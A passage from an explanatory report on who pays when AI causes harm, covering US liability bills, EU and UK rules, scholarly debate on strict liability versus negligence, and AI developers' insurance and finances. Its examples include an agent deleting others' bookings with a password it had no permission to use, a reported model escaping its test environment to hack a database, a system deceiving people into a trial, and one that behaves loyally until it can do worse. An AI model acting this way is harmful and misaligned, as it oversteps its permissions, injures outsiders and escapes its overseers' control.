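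| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from September 2025, not law | Its AI system is defective, lacks a warning or breaks a warranty | Usually all on a developer that can pay |
| Trump America AI Act | Released as a draft in March 2026, not law | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty | Joint and several if both contributed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026, not law | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking | A separate test for each party |
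| CLAIM Act | Released as a draft in October 2026, not law | Its agent causes harm, even if the developer took care | Directed at the developer |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Written for states to adopt | Its model is defective | Joint and several, then by causal contribution |

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Federal bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

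Colorado's law replaces its earlier AI Act. It applies when someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced. If a discriminatory hiring tool costs an applicant $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%, the developer would bear $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The rule gives each a reason to check its own part of the system, but it wouldn't help the truckers, who suffered no discrimination.

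The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* reports that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. A court would dismiss the deployer from the suit if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If such a deployer and the developer both contributed to the harm, they could be jointly and severally liable.

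If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be made to pay in its place. The section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* says the deployer can then seek indemnification from the developer. Deployers therefore have a strong reason to choose their suppliers carefully. A company that runs a free model from a foreign developer might save on fees but take on the developer's liability.

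The bill's definitions do not fit the warehouse case neatly. A "developer" is anyone who designs or codes an AI product, which probably includes the small software company that built the agent. A "deployer" is anyone who uses such a product, which includes the warehouse. Suppose a court found a defect in the agent but none in the underlying model. The software company would owe the truckers $10 million but could pay only $1 million, so the warehouse might have to pay in its place. The warehouse's right to indemnification from the bankrupt software company would be worth very little.

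Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages, includes similar rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) says the bill covers financial harm as well as injury and property damage. The truckers might therefore recover for their lost week of business, the hardest part of their claim under ordinary negligence law. If the design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would also not have to show that a safer one was possible.

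Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, applies only to hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards. Each company would be liable only for its own conduct. The bill would make intent less of an obstacle, but the truckers would still have to argue about which safeguards were reasonable.

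Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would avoid that argument by making developers liable for harm their agents cause, even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the truckers are third parties. Its likely weakness, as with any rule that makes only one party pay, is that a deployer that owes nothing has less reason to take care.

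The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would settle whether frontier models are products by declaring that they all are. If a model is defective, a victim could collect the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough to count in law. The company that paid could then seek to recover the others' shares from them.

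A court dividing the loss would consider how far each company caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the accident. In the warehouse case these factors conflict, because the developer probably knew most about how the model behaves, but the deployer's decision to allow deletions without approval was much closer to the accident.

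The model bill covers models altered by several companies in more detail than the other bills do. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at an October panel thought liability would be harder to establish in such cases. Under the model bill, the original developer would remain liable unless it proved that someone else had substantially changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change had caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, would not be enough. Developers would also have to keep test results and records of the model's behavior for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

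The institute's bill would void any agreement to indemnify the developer for liability under the Act. In the example of the $100 million deployer, the developer would pay its own $3 million. The AI LEAD Act is less strict because it targets only contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A complete ban protects small deployers from one-sided terms, but it stops a large, well-informed deployer from accepting a risk that it can control better than anyone else.

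Victims would still have to prove that the model was defective. If the developer had built in a practical way for a person to approve each deletion and the deployer had switched that feature off, a court might find no defect. The truckers would then have to sue the deployer for negligence and could recover only its $1 million, plus whatever the warehouse owed. The institute has drafted a separate bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove a defect.

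### Europe's new product rules

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026, to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product, except for free open-source software supplied outside a business.

The directive would not help the forty trucking firms, because only individuals can claim. It covers death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but not lost business. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it solely for work, and the loss of data, provided the owner never uses the data for work.

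A resident whose AI-controlled heating floods an apartment would be in a much better position. Suppose the damage is €100,000 and the fault lies in a model that the heating company rented from a large developer. The resident could claim the full amount from either the heating company, as the manufacturer, or the developer, as the maker of a defective component, because the two are jointly and severally liable. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the resident.

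The directive also makes the case easier to prove. Once the resident presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both, provided the resident shows they are likely. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

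One rule lets a small software company rely on a contract in which the manufacturer using its software gives up the right to recover money from it. This protects small suppliers from large manufacturers, but it may do little for AI, where the model's supplier is often the larger company.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses as well as consumers bring claims based on fault under national law. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The truckers would therefore need to rely on national law, which differs between member states.

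### Britain's insurer pays first

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles is close to the single-payer arrangement that Bertolini recommends for AI. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

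Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, who loses £500,000. The car's insurer pays the cyclist, and if it believes faulty software caused the crash, it can try to recover the money from the carmaker. The insurer, rather than the cyclist, then has to find experts and wait for the result. It is also better placed than the cyclist to notice that the same fault has caused other accidents.

The cyclist's own carelessness can still reduce the payment. The insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software, or who failed to install an update they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but in some cases it can recover that money from the policyholder. These rules still give owners a reason to take care.

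Few vehicles have yet qualified as self-driving under the Act, and Britain does not plan to have its full authorization system in place until the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence on how often insurers will recover from manufacturers. If insurers usually fail, or decide that the cases cost too much to pursue, vehicle owners will pay for software faults through their premiums, and manufacturers will have less reason to prevent those faults.

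The arrangement also depends on existing motor insurance. British drivers must be insured, and a vehicle's insurer can be traced from its number plate. The warehouse had no equivalent duty to insure its agent, and the truckers would have no register showing who insured it.

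## Would one simple rule be enough for advanced AI, and which one?

A legislature could skip most of the formulas in these bills and apply one general test to all harm from AI. The main argument for this is that the alternatives are expensive. Small contributors to Superfund sites spent 60% of their money on disputes over who should pay, and asbestos litigation used up $1.38 for every dollar a claimant kept. A single payer can also predict what it will owe without guessing what share a jury might assign to the deployer.

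A simple rule leaves room for contracts, since the developer can charge a careless deployer more or pay a careful one to add safeguards. It also gives companies less to lobby over, because the details of a complex rule can change what companies owe. HHS made vaccine claims much harder to win by editing the Vaccine Injury Table, and the owner of a plant with six small reactors owes one premium or six depending on how the law counts them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that courts are harder to influence because many judges in many states decide the cases, and that industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit liability.

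The record of other industries supports only part of this argument. Superfund's basic rule is simple, because the government can make any one polluter pay the full cost. The expensive disputes came afterward, when the firms sued one another over their shares. A simple rule can therefore keep the victim out of the dispute over shares without preventing that dispute.

### Weil's case for strict liability

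Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the legal category that covers blasting and keeping tigers. Such activities are uncommon and put others at great risk even when people are careful, and anyone who engages in one is strictly liable.

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask how people carry out an activity but seldom whether they should do it at all, the same problem Shavell illustrated with careful drivers. Weil therefore expects courts to ask whether a developer did the usual testing, but not whether it should have released a model it didn't understand. If a criminal got around the model's safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

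Best practice may also not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to wait until safety methods improved. Weil doesn't expect this to stop useful innovation. He argues that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disputes this account of negligence in his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find a developer careless for releasing a model it could not make safe. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted the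 model's behavior. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI instead told the court that it had tested its model thoroughly. He is probably right that the law allows these claims, but it is still unclear how judges will treat a developer that did everything its competitors do.

### Charging for disasters nobody could pay for

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay more than it has. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter, in cases that could easily have gone much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit patients honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that deceives people might have caused a catastrophe.

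A court would set the extra amount by dividing the expected harm that the developer could never pay for by the number of near-miss cases likely to reach judgment. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million of it. The extra damages in near-miss cases would have to cover the other $9.9 billion.

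| Near-miss cases expected to reach judgment | Punitive damages in each | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $495 million | Yes |
| 2 | $4.95 billion | Yes |
| 0.05 (a 1 in 20 chance of one case) | $198 billion | No |

Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are rare. Punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times what a developer can pay if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, but only ten times what it can pay if ten occur. The harm in the example is 100 times what the developer can pay, so the method needs about 100 near misses per catastrophe. The most dangerous systems might produce the fewest near misses, because a system that understood its situation could act loyally until it had a chance to do something much worse.

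Courts would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts on AI risk disagree about it by more than a factor of ten. Raising the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would make every award in the table ten times as large.

Weil's method also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, so victims seeking them under a no-fault rule would normally still have to prove fault. In 2003 the US Supreme Court also held that punitive damages far above nine times the victim's loss will seldom be constitutional. If the trial patients had lost $5 million, an award of $495 million would be 99 times their loss. The method would require judges to accept that a penalty for endangering millions of people can be out of proportion to the injuries of the few who sue.

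### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill that would add strict liability to state law without the punitive damages Weil proposes. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether they are.

The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The thresholds for deaths and injuries can be met by a single event or by the total from all of a developer's models over twelve months.

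Under the bill, only frontier developers are liable. A company qualifies if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Each state can choose a different threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, applies the threshold to the model instead of the company. If a company trained one model above the threshold and later released a smaller one below it that caused a disaster, the company would be liable under the bill but not under the summary's version. The bill's version is better because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. Neither version covers a newcomer that has always stayed below the threshold.

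A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care or followed industry practice, or that the model had acted on its own. Frontier developers that had contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable. Deployers and users would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The bill would void any contract that makes someone else indemnify a developer, but it would not require developers to carry insurance.

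The truckers' $10 million loss would be far too small to count. The same accident at a thousand warehouses would cause $10 billion in losses but might still not meet the property trigger, because spoiled food is property damage but a lost week of business probably isn't. If the food were worth $500 million, the truckers would have to argue that the accident had disrupted critical infrastructure.

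The triggers also create sharp cutoffs. Victims of a $900 million fire would have to prove carelessness or a defect, while victims of a $1.1 billion fire would not. More strangely, the twelve-month rule would make each victim's claim depend on whether other victims could prove causation. Suppose 100 families blame one company's chatbots for suicides in the same year. Every family would have a strict liability claim if the chatbots caused all 100 deaths, but none would if the chatbots caused only 99.

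### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main rule for AI. He starts with misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents, or makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Strict liability for all harm would make the developer pay in both cases, and he doubts that any court would accept that.

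In his next example, a university obtains a copy of a model and carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is harmed by a wrong diagnosis. The university should pay, and the developer had no reason to expect its carelessness. A general model can be adapted in so many ways that its developer would struggle to foresee the risks or insure against them. Courts have given a similar reason for refusing to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable for defects in the finished product.

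His most important argument is about benefits that developers don't capture. Suppose a medical chatbot would bring $100 million of benefits a year, of which its developer would keep $15 million as profit. Even after every sensible precaution, its mistakes would cause $20 million of harm a year, leaving the public $80 million better off. Under strict liability the developer would lose $5 million a year, so it would withdraw the product. Under negligence it would owe nothing for those mistakes, so it would keep its $15 million and continue. The developer could raise its prices, as Weil suggests, but only if it can charge the people who benefit.

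Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidize activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidized developer would still have a reason to make its chatbot refuse any risky question, such as one about the safe dose of a common medicine. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answers, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing this well.

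A strict rule limited to catastrophes would not apply to most of these examples. The crypto theft and the single wrong diagnosis are far too small for the ARCH Act, so they would stay under ordinary law. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for dangerous capabilities on the grounds that courts could not draw a clear line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself and one that can find flaws in complicated code. The Act largely avoids this problem because it is easier to count deaths than to classify a model's abilities.

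A rule limited to catastrophes still has two problems. If millions of people used the medical chatbot, 100 fatal mistakes in a year could trigger the ARCH Act, even if the chatbot had saved 10,000 lives. A legislature could fix this by applying the rule only to harm from a single event. The harder problem is that attackers and defenders can use the same technology. As models that can exploit software flaws become common, releasing another one may help companies repair their systems more than it helps criminals break in. A strictly liable developer would pay for a catastrophic attack but earn little from the repairs, while a court applying negligence could weigh the benefit of the repairs against the harm from attacks.

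### Why not product or vicarious liability?

Product liability is a popular middle course, but it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. It would miss the following cases, in which nobody has bought the model. An employee might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and use them to kill people. A developer might use an unreleased model as a sales agent, and the agent could encourage a mentally ill person's delusions about his brother until he attacks the brother. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into another company's database.

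Negligence covers all three situations if the developer was careless and could have foreseen the harm. Florida's highest court has held, for example, that a laboratory holding anthrax owes a duty of care to people a thief might poison with it. Ramakrishnan's examples are a convincing reason not to rely on product liability alone, but they do not count against strict liability in general, because the ARCH Act covers development and training as well as release.

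Product liability can also focus a jury on the wrong thing. In many cases, the jury has to compare a product's design with a safer alternative, even when the real failure was not the design but too little testing or too few staff watching for misuse. Some courts also ask how safe buyers would expect a product to be. After a third party turned fertilizer into a bomb, one court dismissed the victims' claim partly because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. The truckers would face the same difficulty, since they never bought the agent.

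Other scholars would make developers vicariously liable, so that a developer pays for its model's wrongs much as an employer pays for an employee's. A court would then have to decide whether the model had been careless. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made up the answer, a court might call that careless. If it relied on a bad database from its developer, the model may have acted reasonably, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability even though the mistake was its own. A court could compare the model's error rate with that of human professionals, but this test would stop working once most of those professionals use the same model.

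### Two repairs to negligence

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps and wants courts to fill two of them. The first is that people usually owe strangers no duty of care to avoid harm that is only financial or emotional. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the developer did not intend the fraud and the agent is not a legal person. He would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

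This would help the truckers with the weakest part of their case. Someone who logged into the booking platform with another person's password and deleted forty firms' bookings would probably have broken the law. The truckers could then argue that the developer's duty covered their lost week of business as well as the spoiled food.

The second repair makes carelessness easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a teenager to kill himself, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness. They could define a malfunction as an act that would be a crime if a person did it, a breach of clear public expectations about safety, or behavior that the developer had tried to prevent. A stronger version would require the developer to prove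 that it had been careful.

For the clearest failures, this comes close to strict liability, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. It would help the truckers less. The manager told the agent to clear some space, whatever it took, so the developer would say that the agent had followed a reckless order. The two sides would argue over whether the agent had malfunctioned.

### When a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer

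Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's point that negligence gives a developer with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. His example is a developer worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below show what each choice would cost.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of the harm | Price plus expected harm to everyone | Price plus what a strictly liable developer expects to pay |
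|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would buy the basic one. A negligence rule does better if courts require the advanced program. The developer would then pay $50 million and owe nothing, less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with only the basic program.

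But if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would not comply. It would spend $10 million on the basic program and risk bankruptcy, since $60 million is much less than $200 million. Complying would be cheaper only if the developer were worth more than $30 billion. Under strict liability, it would buy the comprehensive program only if it were worth more than $37.5 billion, so negligence has only a modest advantage here. Under either rule, a $5 billion company would take less care than a $200 billion risk deserves.

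### Different rules for different harms

In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that broad strict liability may cost victims more than it saves them. Many injured people already have health insurance that pays their medical bills. If AI companies also have to insure against those injuries, they pass the cost on in their prices, and customers pay twice for overlapping cover. If, for example, strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries a year but added $30 million to the total cost of insurance, the people it was meant to protect would be $20 million worse off.

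This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every small AI accident, particularly when the victims are customers. It is a weaker reason to reject a rule limited to catastrophes, because that rule would duplicate much less insurance. It also barely applies to strangers such as the truckers, who don't pay the developer's prices.

According to Ramakrishnan, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue in their forthcoming article *Untangling AI Liability* that some AI harms belong under negligence, while others call for product liability, strict liability or no liability. Each kind of harm could then have a rule that suits it, but lawyers would first argue about which rule applied.

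Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes sorting harm from agents by what went wrong between the person and the machine. A court would read the log of instructions and actions, find the harmful step and ask four questions:

1. Had a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller tasks connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the agent have permission to take the step?
4. Was the step risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

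Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man set the goal but did not choose the means. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for how the contractor does the job. Liability could instead fall on the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a confirmation step.

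If the agent had pursued a goal nobody had given it, Yao would call this "autonomous drift" and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. If the person had controlled every step, Yao would treat the agent as an ordinary tool under existing product law. When a person follows an AI system's advice, liability would depend on whether the system had clearly shown its sources and uncertainty.

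In the warehouse incident, the manager set a goal, and the agent deleted bookings to reach it. The agent used the password without permission and did not ask before an irreversible act that harmed outsiders. The deployer or the developer would probably be liable, and the manager might share the fault for saying "whatever it takes". The truckers would prefer to call the deletion a new goal, which the same log could also support, because the developer would then be strictly liable.

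Yao's questions are practical and give companies a reason to keep good records, but they don't settle how to divide the loss between the developer and the deployer, or what happens when neither can pay. The company most likely to be sued also usually controls the records. Yao would let courts hold missing records against that company. Nobody has yet tested Yao's method on a set of decided cases.

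### Do the simple rules stay simple in court?

Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused their injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, victims must show that the test would have found the problem and that the developer would have fixed it. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the cause through a model's inner workings.

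Courts have often made this kind of proof easier. In 1998 Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that if carelessness makes a type of accident more likely and such an accident happens, a jury can infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient toward people harmed by AI, especially when the developer was clearly at fault.

Under strict liability, the court no longer has to ask about the missing test, but victims still have to show that the model caused the harm. Causation may be the hardest question when someone who was already mentally ill kills himself after talking to a chatbot. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would quietly consider the developer's fault anyway, or dismiss more cases for lack of proof.

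The ARCH Act handles misuse more simply than negligence does, because it makes no exception for it. If a terrorist used a frontier model to build a weapon that killed 100 people, the developer would be liable even if the terrorist had defeated excellent safeguards. Under negligence, the result might depend on the state. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that states already disagree about when a gun maker is liable for a mass shooting, and they expect similar disagreement over AI. A developer selling the same model nationwide could therefore face several different standards even if every state applied negligence.

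Both rules are hard to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can keep a record of what customers do with a model on its own servers, but not of what people do with copies on their own computers, so the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer might choose open release partly because it leaves less evidence. Under negligence, a court could at least treat an unjustified open release as careless, but the victims would still have to connect the model to the attack.

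The ARCH Act makes a developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm. Suppose a developer releases a model, a second company retrains it, and an anonymous programmer removes its safeguards. Three years later, someone uses the altered copy to shut down a power grid. The victims would have to show which model the copy came from and that the developer should have foreseen such a shutdown. If the second company were also a frontier developer, the two would argue over how much each had contributed to the harm.

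## Could AI developers and their insurers pay for a catastrophe?

Making a developer strictly liable for a disaster helps victims only as far as the developer and its insurers can pay. Trout estimated in December 2025 that commercial insurers could cover one company for about $20 billion at most. The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, each provide a few billion dollars of cover, and some companies hold several. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital, but it also has to support their policies on homes, cars and everything else.

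Trout then used finances from mid-2025 to assess whether each developer could survive a sudden $20 billion bill. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, so the bill would probably have bankrupted it unless its investors put in more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI. He thought xAI was safer than other startups because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it.

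### What the developers have now

Anthropic could now pay that bill six times over. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that, before the company listed its shares, people familiar with the sale expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

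Only the cash could pay victims quickly. Most revenue goes on running the business. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the first half was $1.6 billion, and at that rate, paying $20 billion would take about six years of profits. A high valuation helps a company raise money by selling new shares, but investors may not want them after a catastrophe. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, just because they had seen more of its finances.

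Anthropic has also promised much of its money to others. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's reading of the prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for what was left. For example, if it had $100 billion and owed $200 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers for broken contracts, the victims would collect $40 billion, assuming all the debts ranked equally.

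Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025 and ended the year with roughly $127 billion in cash and securities. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion and roughly $82 billion in cash and securities, and has since sought to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, but Mint reports that its losses grew in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

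SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That figure includes its rocket and satellite businesses. Company law generally protects a parent from its subsidiaries' debts, so if SpaceX keeps its AI business in a separate company, victims might be unable to collect compensation from the rest of the group.

Whether these sums are enough depends on the size of the disaster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and the cost of COVID-19 to the United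 States at roughly $16 trillion. The table shows who could pay for losses of each size if Anthropic were liable, had $20 billion of insurance and could use all the cash it held in June to pay victims.

| Size of the loss | Insurers | Anthropic | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | $10 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $100 billion (AIUC's catastrophe) | $20 billion | $80 billion | nothing |
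| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the United States) | $20 billion | $131.7 billion | $15.8 trillion |

The new figures weaken one argument against strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion risk, a strictly liable developer would buy the best safety program only if the company were worth more than $37.5 billion. Anthropic has more than three times that in cash. Insolvency remains a serious problem for smaller developers and for any developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic.

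### What insurers will cover

No AI developer can buy $20 billion of liability insurance. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). That is 1.5% of Trout's ceiling. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

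AI catastrophes are hard to insure mainly because one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If the businesses all use the same model and its failure would hit all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second case.

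Insurers also struggle to see how their customers use AI, and they have little idea what a typical accident costs. CSIS notes that false content from AI cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million after criminals used AI to imitate its executives.

Most businesses that use AI rely on insurance policies that don't mention it. A general liability policy pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, and a technology errors policy covers software firms' professional mistakes. Such policies probably cover some AI accidents, which insurers call silent cover. PYMNTS reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent and therefore largely unpriced. Some people in the industry think warnings like this are exaggerated and serve to sell new products.

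Insurers are now preparing to remove silent cover, which is cover for AI harms that a policy doesn't mention. In January 2026, the body that writes standard policy wording for much of the American market introduced an optional exclusion for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to a report CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

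A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI, but some insurers may never do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that if they imposed exclusions, it would advise clients to go elsewhere. But the wording can be very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

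Cyber insurers, by contrast, have begun to cover AI explicitly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But the amounts are often small. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, which would pay a twentieth of the truckers' losses. The policy might not pay even that, because cyber policies usually assume that an intruder broke in. There may be no intruder when a company's own agent deletes records with a working password, as happened at PocketOS and in the warehouse incident.

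A few specialist insurers sell cover designed for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and Munich Re and AIUC each offer up to $50 million. Any of these limits would be enough to pay the truckers' $10 million, if the policy covered that kind of accident. If the same accident happened at a thousand warehouses and one company owed the whole $10 billion, a $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of that.

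A deployer without adequate insurance can't count on the developer to cover its losses either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. A small software company that had paid $200,000 for model access in that time could recover at most that amount, however much it owed the truckers.

Large developers can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. This may bring tax advantages and access to reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. But money a developer puts into its captive was already available to victims, and the captive's managers have little independence from the company they are supposed to assess.

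### When insurance makes people safer

Despite moral hazard, insurance can reduce harm if insurers reward precautions or refuse to cover reckless customers. Trout offers a framework for predicting which effect will be larger. He first looks for reasons a firm would take too little care without insurance. If there are none, insurers have nothing to correct and can only make matters worse. He then asks whether insurers have the means and the incentive to change what the firm does.

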